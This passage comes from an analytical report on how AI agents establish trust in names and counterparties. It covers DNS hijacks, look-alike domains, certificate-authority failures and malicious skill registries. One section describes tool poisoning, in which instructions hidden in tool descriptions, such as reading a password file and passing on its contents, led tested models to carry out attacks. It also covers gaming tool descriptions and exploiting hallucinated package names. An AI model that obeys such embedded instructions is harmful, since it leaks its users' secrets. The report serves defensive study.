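If the attackers control the registry, they can also delete the DS record, so that the domain looks unsigned, or replace it with a hash of their own key, so that their false records verify. As a network operator wrote in a 2019 discussion on the NANOG mailing list, *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking*, "If someone owns your registry account, you're screwed." Keeping the registry's private key in secure hardware may not help, since an automated signing system normally signs whatever the registry's database contains. The real DS record stays in resolvers' caches for a while, so some clients would reject the false answers until it expired.

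Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) records have a similar weakness. They list the CAs that may issue certificates for a domain, and a CA must check them before issuing one. The booking company could authorize only Let's Encrypt and, with an extension to the standard, only its own account there. But CAA records are DNS records, so whoever hijacks the domain can delete them.

CAA becomes useful once the owner has the domain back. Because a CA may reuse a domain check for up to 200 days, an attacker who passed the check during a 90-minute hijack might obtain more certificates weeks later. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that restoring a strict CAA record prevents this. Limiting issuance to one account matters because the attacker may have used the same CA as the owner. Google recommends this setup and wants CAs to shorten the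 reuse period.

CAs must also now run their checks from several network locations, a method called multi-perspective issuance corroboration. It addresses routing attacks, in which an attacker diverts traffic meant for another address from part of the internet. A CA that checks from only one location may be in the affected part. Google, which led the work on the rule that took effect in March 2025, reports that the method worked against real routing hijacks that researchers staged ethically. The method should also make Kaminsky's attack harder to use against a CA, because the attacker would have to poison several resolvers at once. It doesn't help when a registry publishes the false record, because every location then receives the same false answer.

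A registry lock may work better if the attacker has stolen only a password. CircleID's *Kudos to ccTLD Registries for Taking Measures to Improve Security* describes how a lock blocks automated changes to a domain until someone completes an offline security procedure. A thief with only the booking company's registrar login therefore couldn't change its domain. An intruder who can edit the registry's zone directly could probably bypass the lock.

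The owner of book.example can do a lot to secure its own accounts but very little to secure the registry. Its main choice is which top-level domain to use, which it makes before registering the name. The risk can be hard to foresee, however, and Google had little reason to expect an attack through American Samoa's top-level domain.

### Inheriting what someone abandoned

Some of the worst cases involved no break-in. The registry for .mobi ran its WHOIS server, a public directory of who has registered each domain, at an address under dotmobiregistry.net. It later moved the server and let the old domain expire. In August 2024 researchers at the security firm watchTowr bought the domain for $20 and set up their own WHOIS server there. Within days more than 135,000 machines had sent it queries, because their software still used the old address.

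When watchTowr ran its test, the rules let a certificate authority (CA) verify control of a domain by emailing the contact listed in WHOIS. watchTowr found that the CA GlobalSign would have accepted a watchTowr email address as the contact for microsoft.mobi, but stopped before requesting a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum has since voted to phase out checks based on WHOIS and email, which Google describes as proven vulnerable.

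Top-level domains, like ordinary ones, depend on name servers whose own domain names can expire. In December 2020 Almroth found that scpt-network.com, one of the name-server domains listed for the Democratic Republic of Congo's .cd, had expired and was for sale (*Hijacking the top-level domain of a sovereign state*). Almroth bought it before anyone else could and temporarily received half of the DNS traffic for .cd. SecurityWeek reported that the rest went to servers at a South African internet exchange, which kept the domain running.

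A DNS record that still points to a server its owner has given up is called a dangling record. Suppose the booking company tests an agent at beta.book.example on a rented cloud server, then cancels the server but forgets to delete the DNS record. The cloud provider may later give the same address to another customer, who can then answer for beta.book.example and pass a file-based challenge to get a certificate for it. The certificate would not cover book.example, but a client that accepts any agent under the company's domain would also accept one run by that customer.

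If an old discovery record points to an agent's description on a cloud service the company no longer rents, somebody else may be able to publish a new description there. Companies that often replace their agents will have more old records to clean up, especially under ANS, where each version of an agent adds its own records.

If the booking company goes out of business and book.example expires, the next buyer becomes its rightful owner. That buyer can sign the zone, publish CAA records and obtain certificates, and all the checks will correctly confirm that the buyer controls the domain. But a travel agent program that added book.example to its list of trusted services two years ago, because of the company's good record, will send the next traveller's card details to a stranger. The former owner may also still hold a certificate that is valid for up to 200 days after the domain changes hands.

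### book.example under attack

Suppose attackers take over the .example registry for 90 minutes, about as long as the busiest burst of Google and YouTube certificates in September. They point book.example to their own name servers and get a certificate for it from an honest CA. The travel agent program then looks up the name to book the three nights in Lisbon.

At Bronze, the client checks only the server certificate, and the attackers' certificate passes. The connection to book.example looks ordinary, so the travel agent sends the card details.

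At Silver, the client also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in DNS. If the attackers have replaced the DS record and published a fingerprint of their own certificate, the comparison succeeds. If they have deleted the DS record, the domain looks unsigned, and the client falls back to the Bronze check, which also succeeds. Silver helps only if the attackers leave the old DS record in place or the resolver still has it cached. The name then fails to resolve, and the travel agent cannot tell this from a registry's mistake like the one in Germany.

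Gold adds proof that the public log contains the agent's registration. The real entry would expose the attackers if the client compared the certificate on record with the one it just received. But the attackers can pass the domain check, and 90 minutes should be plenty of time to register their own agent as, say, version 1.4.1. The travel agent would then see a genuine log entry, a few minutes old, for a newer version of an agent it already uses. If the attackers could block access to the log, they might not need to register an agent, because the client could fall back to Silver.

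The log entry would at least be permanent, so the company could find it afterwards and revoke the registration. Until then, the attackers would keep a possibly long-lived identity certificate for an agent at book.example and could present it without controlling DNS. A payment tool would accept their agent unless it detected a revocation or compared the certificate with the fingerprint in the restored DNS.

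Other agent systems could turn a brief hijack into lasting damage in the same way. In the MCP registry, the attackers could put their own key in DNS, log in as the owner of the example.book namespace and publish a malicious server. Repairing the DNS record would not remove the server from the registry. With Web Bot Auth, they could replace the company's key file and sign requests as book.example. A website that cached the false key might keep accepting those signatures after the hijack ended.

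### Whether an alternative would be safer

Defenders of DNS can fairly object that every other system has a root of control too. Thieves can take over a GitHub account as well as a domain, and both Project NANDA's index and the hierarchy that Zhang and colleagues propose would need an operator. A new registry would not necessarily be more secure than Ghana's, and an attacker who broke into a single worldwide index could reach every agent in it.

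An agent could do without a registry by using its public key as its name. Nobody can seize such a name without stealing the private key. But the travel agent still has to learn which key belongs to the booking company, and whoever supplies that information becomes the new root of control. Recovery is also harder than with a hijacked domain, whose owner can appeal to a registry and have false certificates revoked. If the company loses its only key, it loses the name, and if a thief copies the key, no one has the authority to take the name back.

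The objection is a good reason to keep DNS, but it does not justify the way agent systems use it. In the example, the address, the CA's check, the fingerprint and the new ANS registration all depend on the same records. One break-in at the registry can falsify all four, so a client that checks them does not have four independent pieces of evidence. Another test adds real protection only if attackers would have to break into something else to pass it.

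ANS could add such a test by accepting a new version of an agent only if the previous version's key had signed the request. The attackers in the Gold example would not have that key. The company would still need a way to recover if it lost the key, but if a new domain check were enough, the attackers would claim to have lost it. The Registration Authority could instead require proof from a company register or impose a waiting period of several days. Honest operators who lost their keys would then have to wait too, perhaps with their booking agent offline during the holiday season.

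## Genuine names that mislead

An attacker would have to break in somewhere to take over book.example, but could register book-lisbon.example in a few minutes for a small fee. The buyer controls the new name, so a CA will issue a certificate for it and an agent registry can list it.

The traveller needs three things from a name. It has to be authentic, meaning that the party answering to it is entitled to it. It has to be the name the traveller meant. And whoever holds it has to be honest. A certificate can be valid when any of these fails. The attackers who hijacked Ghana's registry held valid certificates for Google's names. The buyer of book-lisbon.example would hold a valid certificate for a name the traveller never meant. If the real booking company decided to keep its customers' deposits, its certificate would stay valid too.

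### Letters that look alike

Domain names once allowed only the letters A to Z, digits and hyphens. Internationalized domain names (IDNs) added other alphabets without changing the DNS servers. The browser uses an encoding called Punycode to convert such a name into plain characters and puts xn-- in front. For example, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at, and DNS handles only the second form.

Some alphabets share letter shapes. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical to a reader, but a computer treats them as different characters. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned about this in *The Homograph Attack* in February 2002, before the standard for domain names with non-Latin characters was finished. To demonstrate it, they registered a version of microsoft.com with a Russian "с" and two Russian "о"s. They also described a worse attack, in which a criminal registers a look-alike of a bank's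 name, passes all traffic on to the real bank, and breaks into popular sites to point their links at the look-alike. Customers would click the link, perhaps bookmark the site, and give away their passwords for years.

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher considered several remedies. Banning names that mix alphabets would be simple, but they thought it would block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com. Browsers could also color the foreign letters, or compare a requested name with similar-looking registered ones and warn the user.

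By 2017 the main browsers displayed the xn-- form whenever a name mixed alphabets in a suspicious way. Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, got around this by spelling "apple" entirely in Cyrillic, which has a look-alike for each of its letters. Zheng bought xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as apple.com. Zheng reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox in January, and Google fixed it in Chrome 58 that April. Mozilla refused to change Firefox because its developers argued that software could not detect look-alikes written wholly in one alphabet, and that registries and domain owners had to deal with them. Pindrop's *Unicode Domain Phishing Attack Targets Browsers* quotes researchers who got a free Let's Encrypt certificate for their own look-alike domain in five minutes. Chrome then displayed the word "Secure" next to the domain.

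### What the display rules catch

Chrome now checks each part of a name separately and falls back to the xn-- form if the part fails any of a dozen or so tests. Three of the tests in Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* bear directly on impostors:

- Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters may not appear together. Plain Latin letters may mix only with Chinese, Japanese and Korean.
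- If every letter has a Latin look-alike, Chrome shows the xn-- form, unless the top-level domain is one where that alphabet is common, such as .ru. This is the test that catches Zheng's domain.
- Chrome strips accents and swaps each character for its plainest look-alike. If the result matches one of the most popular domains, as googlé.com does, the name stays in its xn-- form.

Chrome also shows a full-page warning when a name resembles one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently spent time on. These protections help big brands most. Chrome would probably display bóok.example as written, because it uses one alphabet and the booking company is not famous. The warning would appear only for people who already used the real site.

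Registries have their own rules, and Firefox once relied on them. It displayed foreign letters only under top-level domains whose anti-spoofing policies Mozilla had checked, according to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*. Mozilla replaced that system in 2012, and its developers later explained that it could not keep up with the number of new top-level domains. The large registries do bar most mixing of alphabets. A Chromium developer checked .com for names that a stricter mixing rule would affect and, writing from memory in Mozilla's bug tracker, put the count at zero. But a rule against mixing does not block a name written wholly in Cyrillic, such as Zheng's .com name.

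For *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018) searched 154 million registered names and found about 1.47 million internationalized ones (IDNs). They turned each IDN into an image, compared it with images of the 1,000 most popular domains, and found 1,516 close look-alikes, 91 of which appeared identical to the original. Ownership records existed for 1,111 of the look-alikes, and the brands themselves held only 73. Three blacklists together had flagged 100 of the look-alikes.

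Most of the look-alikes were idle, however. In a sample of 100, 85 did not load, returned errors, were for sale, or held only advertising or test pages. The team found one live attack, on the payment service Alipay. The team also generated 42,671 convincing look-alikes of the same 1,000 domains by changing one letter at a time, and only 237 of them were registered. It tried to register ten through GoDaddy, which approved them all.

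Browsers still let some look-alike names through afterwards. *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) ran more than 9,000 test cases against browser versions from 2015 to 2020. Every browser had weaknesses, and Chrome had at one point stopped blocking some look-alikes that it had blocked before. In a user study, the names that browsers did not block still fooled people.

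### Most phishing needs no look-alike

Criminals could therefore use far more of these names than they do. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) examined 1,542,922 domains that phishers used over a year and found only 2,655 IDNs, or 0.17%. ICANN (2026), the body that coordinates domain names, found that security lists had flagged 0.09% of all IDNs, compared with 0.47% of ordinary names. Some good look-alikes may escape the lists, but a great many would have to do so for IDNs to make up a large share of phishing domains.

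Phishers mostly use cruder methods. In Interisle's data, 137,860 domains (8.9%) contained a well-known brand name spelled correctly, such as "usps" for the US Postal Service, with other words around it. That is 52 times the number of IDNs. Most of the rest contained no exact brand name. Some of those were imitations with misspelled names, which Interisle did not count, and others were strings of random characters. Many people cannot tell which part of a web address is the domain, and some never look.

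About 13% of the attacks used free subdomains at hosting companies. Vercel, for example, gives each new project an address based on the project's name, and phishers used this to get pancake-swapv2.vercel.app and hundreds of similar addresses to attack users of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap. Such an address comes with a working encrypted connection, so the phisher does not have to apply for a certificate. The browser padlock, which marks an encrypted connection, was never meant to show that a site is honest. By the end of 2020 it had become useless for that purpose, since 84% of phishing sites had encrypted connections, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association.

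Many ordinary names also have dishonest owners. According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, nearly 85 million names were newly registered under generic top-level domains in 2025, and 8.5 million of them were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle projects that the true share of malicious purchases may be closer to 20% than 10%. An agent that trusted a counterparty because it had a domain and a certificate would be accepting credentials that the malicious owners of at least one in ten of these new names could present.

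### The company name in the address bar

Extended validation (EV) was supposed to deal with this. Browsers used to show an EV certificate's verified company name next to the address, often in green, so customers could see who ran the site.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll set up a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment processor of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll then got an EV certificate for his company from the CA Comodo. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) reports that he spent under an hour and about $177. Safari hid the web address and displayed only "Stripe, Inc" (Willison, 2017), so an attacker would not have needed a convincing domain.

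Comodo had followed the rules. Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that registering a company name does not make it unique in the world, and that Carroll did control both the company and the domain. Comodo revoked the certificate anyway in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. Helme suspected it did so because it disliked looking bad. The next month, another CA issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. When people complained, a participant in Mozilla's security policy forum (2018) replied that issuing it fully complied with the EV guidelines.

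Apple removed the company name from Safari in 2018, and Hunt treated that as decisive in *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead*. Before Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in autumn 2019, Google's researchers had hidden it from some Chrome users and found no meaningful change in their behavior.

Part of this failure may not carry over to agents. Browsers showed people a company name, which they rarely looked at and which two companies can share. A program could instead compare the jurisdiction and registration number, which would have distinguished Kentucky's Stripe from Delaware's, but it would need to know the right number beforehand. A travel agent program could get that number from an earlier contract with the booking company, but not from the website it is trying to check. If the traveller has never dealt with the company, the program can learn from the number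 only that somebody registered a business, which Carroll did for $100.

### Agents compare bytes but choose by description

Look-alike letters are a smaller problem for software than for people. A program that has stored book.example will not confuse it with bóok.example, because the two consist of different bytes. Password managers already protect people this way, by filling in a password only on the exact domain they saved it for. The software is vulnerable when it first receives the name. If the traveller pastes in a look-alike from an email, or the agent copies one from a web page, the software will compare every later connection with the wrong name.

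Agents also face a problem that browsers never had: a language model can make up a name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with software packages. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and every package the code relied on was checked against the official lists. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

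To exploit this, an attacker has to guess which name a model will invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. So an attacker could query a popular model, collect the names that keep appearing, and register them. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tried a harmless version by uploading an empty package under the invented name huggingface-cli, which had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

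The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent fewer names. Many agents can now also look up a package before they install it. But that check fails once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists and has a genuine owner. A safer rule is that an agent connects only to names it gets from its user, its configuration or a list that someone maintains, never to names it has produced from memory.

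Taking names from a list adds another weakness, because the agent has to choose among the entries. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. The site describes itself as a skill registry "with vector search", which means it matches the meaning of a request against the publishers' own descriptions. This gives an advantage to the publisher who writes the best description, regardless of what the skill does.

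That advantage can be large. Faghih and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that did the same job and edited only the description of one. The edits included a claim that the tool was the most effective for the purpose. With the best combination of edits, GPT-4.1 and a small open model used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. A dishonest booking agent could edit its description in the same way to win the Lisbon booking from a better agent, without lying about its name or breaking into anything.

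An AI model reads a tool's description as text, and that text can also contain instructions, such as to read a file of passwords first and pass its contents along. Researchers call this tool poisoning. It can work even if the model never uses the poisoned tool, because the model reads all the descriptions before it picks one. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,312 such attacks, built around 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, carrying out 72.8% of the attacks, and every model refused fewer than 3% of them. More capable models were often easier to exploit, apparently because they were better at following instructions. These models are old by now, so the figures don't measure how often the agents of late 2026 would carry out such attacks.

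Signing an agent card does not protect against a hidden instruction that the booking company put there itself, because the signature only shows that the card has not been altered since it was signed.

### What attackers have put in the registries

In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported an early case, the npm package postmark-mcp. It posed as the MCP server of Postmark, an email service, and worked properly for fifteen versions. The next version sent its author a hidden copy of every email.

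ClawHub became the main target a few months later. It opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by early February, Koi had audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 came from a single operation, ClawHavoc. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) later put the operation's total at 1,184 malicious skills, 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. The attackers also distributed password-stealing software through 12 publisher accounts they had taken over.

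Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely:

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, February 2026 data | 3,984 | 76, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49, judged likely | 1.9% |

The second row comes from Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and a companion *Technical Report* (2026), and the third from the academic audit *ClawdPwned*. The ClawHavoc campaign explains most of the gap. Without its skills, Koi's count would fall to 6 out of 2,522, lower than either of the others. The totals therefore depend heavily on the day of the scan, how much the site had already removed, and what the researchers counted as malicious. The *Technical Report* also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of skills, but that figure includes careless work by honest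 developers.

Some publishers made little effort to hide. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, analyzed 314 skills from one ClawHub user, hightower6eu, who consistently used them to deliver malware. Other publishers used names that looked official. In June, Manifold Security found that 23 of 1,508 ClawHub entries came from third parties but had names beginning with @OpenClaw/ or @ClawHub/. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, reports that there was no evidence of malicious code in the 23 entries, and that ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed them all within two days.

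Attackers then turned to copying popular skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that they had added code to the copies that would steal passwords later. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads.

In November, the firm AIR Security described a campaign in which an attacker exploited several signs of trust. Since July, the attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills, such as ponytail. Each contained a real updater program from the text editor Notepad++, with the developer's valid signature. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed in the same folder, which installed a password stealer. AIR found 487 public code repositories still containing these files, including 20 from real developers that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token.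 One of the skills was still listed on the marketplace skills.sh with three independent security audits, all marked PASS, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

### Would identity checks have stopped them?

Companies that sell agent identity tend to cite such incidents as the reason to buy it. Suppose every publisher had needed to prove control of a domain name, as ANS requires, and clients had checked it.

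| Case | Would the check have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, if the client accepted only a server published under Postmark's own domain |
| Names beginning with @OpenClaw/ | Yes; the publishers could not have proved control of OpenClaw's domain |
| ClawHavoc's mass uploads | Only slowed; the attackers could have bought domains |
| ClawHavoc's 12 stolen accounts | No, unless the attackers lacked the owners' keys |
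| hightower6eu | No; the user was not pretending to be anyone else |
| Cloned skills | Only for users who knew the original publisher and insisted on it |
| "Improved" coding skills | No for most users, who chose a version that openly had another author |
| Real repositories altered with a stolen token | No; the account was genuine |

The check works when someone claims to be a particular organization and the client knows which organization it wants. It fully covers two of the eight rows. In the other six, the publisher either was a stranger using its own name or had stolen a real one.

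Proof of identity could still have helped afterward. If ClawHub had required hightower6eu to prove a legal identity before publishing, it could have removed all 314 skills at once and kept the person from coming back. Without that requirement, banning an account achieves little, and Snyk notes that the same malicious skill often reappears under a new name or author.

Domain names offer some evidence that a stricter check would deter people, though the size of the effect is harder to estimate. Interisle calculates how many names per 10,000 in each group of top-level domains were used for phishing. The rate was 320.5 for 25 new top-level domains, all of which sold names for under $10, and 2.2 for 30 community domains, a type that generally limits who may register. The groups also differ in price and popularity, so eligibility checks cannot explain the whole difference. Within a set of European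 country domains, though, phishing was low everywhere and the fee made little difference, which suggests that something other than price was deterring criminals. Interisle recommends verifying customers' details at registration. A bare domain check of the kind ANS accepts would add almost no deterrence, since phishers already buy domains in batches of thousands.

### Scores, audits and track records

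If an agent's identity cannot show whether it will behave well, somebody has to monitor what it does. ANS and Project NANDA both leave that monitoring to outsiders. Skill marketplaces already publish download counts and scan results as simple scores, but attackers have beaten both.

Popularity is the easiest signal to fake. Tencent reports that in March 2026 the security company Silverfort found a flaw in ClawHub that let people manipulate its rankings. Even an accurate count can mislead. The cloned skills' 1.7 million downloads may have been real, and each one made the next user more confident.

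Audits are better evidence, but an auditor sees only what the publisher submits. The scanners that gave the fake coding skill its three PASS marks missed a malicious file next to a genuine program. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, describes publishers who hide the harmful part from whoever is checking. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) recounts how a security firm got a harmless test skill through every check and then replaced the content the skill linked to.

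A record of past dealings would be harder to fake than either, provided that a bad record stays with its owner. Friedman and Resnick showed in a 2001 paper on cheap pseudonyms that if anyone can discard a bad name and take a new one for free, other people have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, which punishes honest newcomers too. A reputation system for agents would face the same problem. Charging a lot for a name or tying it to a legal person would protect the scores, but would shut out a student who has written a good booking agent. An attacker can also avoid building a good record by taking over a name that already has one, through a stolen account or an expired domain.

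Patient cheats are a problem even when names are expensive. Suppose a dishonest booking agent loses €400 building a good score, at €4 on each of 100 honest bookings. A single theft at the traveller's limit of €600 covers that loss. Since programs can all react to the same good score within minutes, 50 of them might each pay €600 before the first customer arrives in Lisbon and finds no room. The cheat then has €30,000 and abandons the name. Complaints come too late when the harm shows up weeks after the payment.

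The score would be more useful for setting how much money to risk than for deciding whether to trust the agent at all. A new agent might get only small bookings, and ratings might count in proportion to what the raters had paid, which would make fake reviews expensive. The payment tool could also hold the €600 until the traveller has checked in. A cheat with a perfect score would then earn nothing from an invented room, and the traveller would still arrive to find no room but would not lose the money.

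## Issuers that can vouch for any name

The booking company may have chosen a careful CA for book.example, but the travel agent program would accept a certificate for that name from any CA in its root store, including many the company has never dealt with.

An issuer's scope is the set of names for which relying parties will accept its signature. On the web that is normally every domain name, since all CAs can by default issue certificates for any subject (*Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?*, 2022). *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) counts hundreds of root CAs and calls each a single point of failure. Microsoft has the largest root store, with 346 roots according to *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, though one company may own several of them.

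### One failure among a hundred

Suppose a program accepts 100 issuers, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of signing a certificate for somebody with no right to the name. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one issuer fails within the year is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The 0.5% is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. But the calculation shows how little a company gains from choosing its own CA well. If the booking company's CA never failed, the chance of a failure among the other 99 would still be 39.1%, down from 39.4% for all 100.

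The issuers are unlikely to be equally careful. If 99 of them each had a 0.1% chance of failing and one had a 20% chance, the chance that at least one would fail would be 27.5%. Removing the issuer with the 20% chance would cut this to 9.4%.

If each of 100 issuers had a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, and the travel agent accepted only one of them for book.example, the yearly risk to that name would be 0.5% instead of 39%. Limiting scope this way would not make any issuer more careful, so one of the 100 would still fail every two years on average.

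Real failures are also not fully independent, because CAs share software, business partners and attackers. If failures cluster, more years pass without one, but several issuers may fail in the same year. An attacker with a false web certificate must also direct victims to the wrong server, for example by forging DNS answers.

### VeriSign and Comodo

On 29 and 30 January 2001 VeriSign, then a major CA, issued two code-signing certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone posing as a Microsoft employee. Software makers sign programs with such certificates so that customers can check where the programs came from. Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) warned that an attacker could put a malicious program on a web page or in an email, and Windows would name Microsoft as the signer. Windows would still have asked the user's permission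 before running the program, because it stored trust for individual certificates and these two were not yet trusted.

VeriSign's procedure should have prevented this. According to Computerworld's *VeriSign issues fraudulent Microsoft certificates*, the certificates were the highest grade a customer could order online, and VeriSign had to phone a named company representative before issuing one. VeriSign would not confirm whether that step had gone wrong. In a statement quoted in Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates*, it blamed human error and said that routine fraud screening had later caught the mistake. It told Microsoft in mid-March, about six weeks after issuing the certificates. In a statement carried by Information Security News, the head of Microsoft's security response team said there was no evidence that anyone had used them.

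VeriSign revoked both certificates, but Windows could not detect this because VeriSign's code-signing certificates lacked the address of its revocation list. Microsoft had to write an update for every version of Windows since 1995 to protect its customers from VeriSign's mistake.

In the Comodo case ten years later, the attacker obtained certificates without needing to deceive anyone at the CA. Comodo let partner companies check applicants and order certificates for them. It called these partners registration authorities, the term ANS now uses for the organizations that register agents. CRN's *Bogus Comodo SSL Certs Targeted Google, Yahoo In Attack Linked To Iran* reported that the attacker logged in on 15 March 2011 with the stolen username and password of a partner in Southern Europe. The attacker ordered nine certificates, eight of them for websites of Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and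 Mozilla. The ninth was for "global trustee", which is not a domain name.

Comodo (2011) reported that its signing keys had stayed safe. The attacker did not need them, because Comodo's system signed what the partner's account ordered. Comodo noticed within hours and revoked all nine certificates. It knew that the attacker had received at least one, for Yahoo's login page, but not whether the others had arrived. Most of the traffic came from Iran, and the attacker had targeted email and messaging services rather than banks. Comodo argued that only someone who controlled DNS could have used the certificates, so a state was probably behind the attack.

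Mozilla objected in *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) that Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root key. If each partner had used its own intermediate certificate, browsers could have rejected only the compromised partner's certificates. Removing Comodo itself would have risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. Mozilla therefore blocked the false certificates by building their serial numbers into Firefox, and asked Comodo to give every partner a separate intermediate.

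### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA with its origins in a partnership of notaries. It sold web certificates and also issued them for Dutch government services, including citizen logins and vehicle registration. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over its CA servers. The security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012) gives this sequence:

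| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network with the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine check reveals false certificates, and DigiNotar revokes those it finds |
| 4 August | Mass use of a false Google certificate begins in Iran |
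| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government takes operational control and publicly withdraws its trust |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room with a hand scanner, a PIN lock and interlocking doors, and nobody could reach them directly from the internet. The intruder reached them through other machines inside the company and operated them by remote desktop. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, which staff had to activate with a smartcard. At least some keys must have been active, because Fox-IT found that servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically. DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had used the cards.

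DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. Staff discovered the false certificates only when they restored it on 19 July. They revoked three batches over the next eight days, brought in a security firm and believed they had contained the break-in. On 28 July they learned that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a false certificate. The public did not find out until a month later. Mozilla had also kept quiet about Comodo for several days while it prepared its update, and later called that the wrong decision.

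DigiNotar had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which covers Gmail and every other direct subdomain of google.com. The intruder had deleted or altered records on the CA servers, so the company could not compile a full list of the false certificates. Browsers could use a DigiNotar service to check whether a certificate was still valid. The service replied "good" for any serial number it did not recognize, as the standard then prescribed, so it approved the false Google certificate for weeks.

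The log of that service gives the best estimate of how many people the attack reached. Requests about the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT calls this a very rough guide to the number of users, because people can share an address and some old browsers never made such requests. The attackers could probably read victims' email and use it to reset passwords on Facebook and Twitter.

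The requests came in peaks with sudden drops between them. Fox-IT concluded that the attackers had most likely poisoned DNS caches, the kind of attack Kaminsky had made faster three years earlier. Victims would have returned to the real Google each time a forged record expired. DNS had sent them to the wrong server, and the certificate, which should have exposed the fraud, made that server look genuine. The Gmail user received a warning only because Chrome had its own record of which keys to accept for Google.

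Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates containing 53 different names and could not rule out more. The intruder might also have made copies of genuine certificates that differed only in their keys, so DigiNotar's legitimate customers had to replace their certificates too. According to *Mission Accomplished?* (2017), DigiNotar was the first CA that browser makers removed from their root stores over poor security and forged certificates.

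The intruder also left a signature on one of DigiNotar's servers, the same one investigators had seen after the Comodo break-in, so two of that year's failures were probably connected. The simple calculation for 100 issuers assumes that they fail independently.

### Limiting what an issuer may sign

DigiNotar made almost no legitimate use of the power the intruder stole, which was the ability to sign certificates for any domain. In *CAge*, Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) examined certificates from an internet-wide scan and found 1,207 root and intermediate CAs with this power. Of these, 65.8% had signed for names in only one top-level domain or in none, and 787 had never signed for a .com name. More than 200 belonged to German universities and research institutes. Others belonged to companies such as Ford and Disney, which generally signed only for their own sites.

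The web's certificate standard already has a way to remove this unused power. A CA that gives another organization an intermediate certificate can include a name constraint, a list of the domains the new issuer may sign for. Suppose a German university has an intermediate limited to its own domain, and a thief uses its key to sign a certificate for book.example. Every signature in the chain would be valid, but the travel agent program should still reject the chain because book.example is not on the list.

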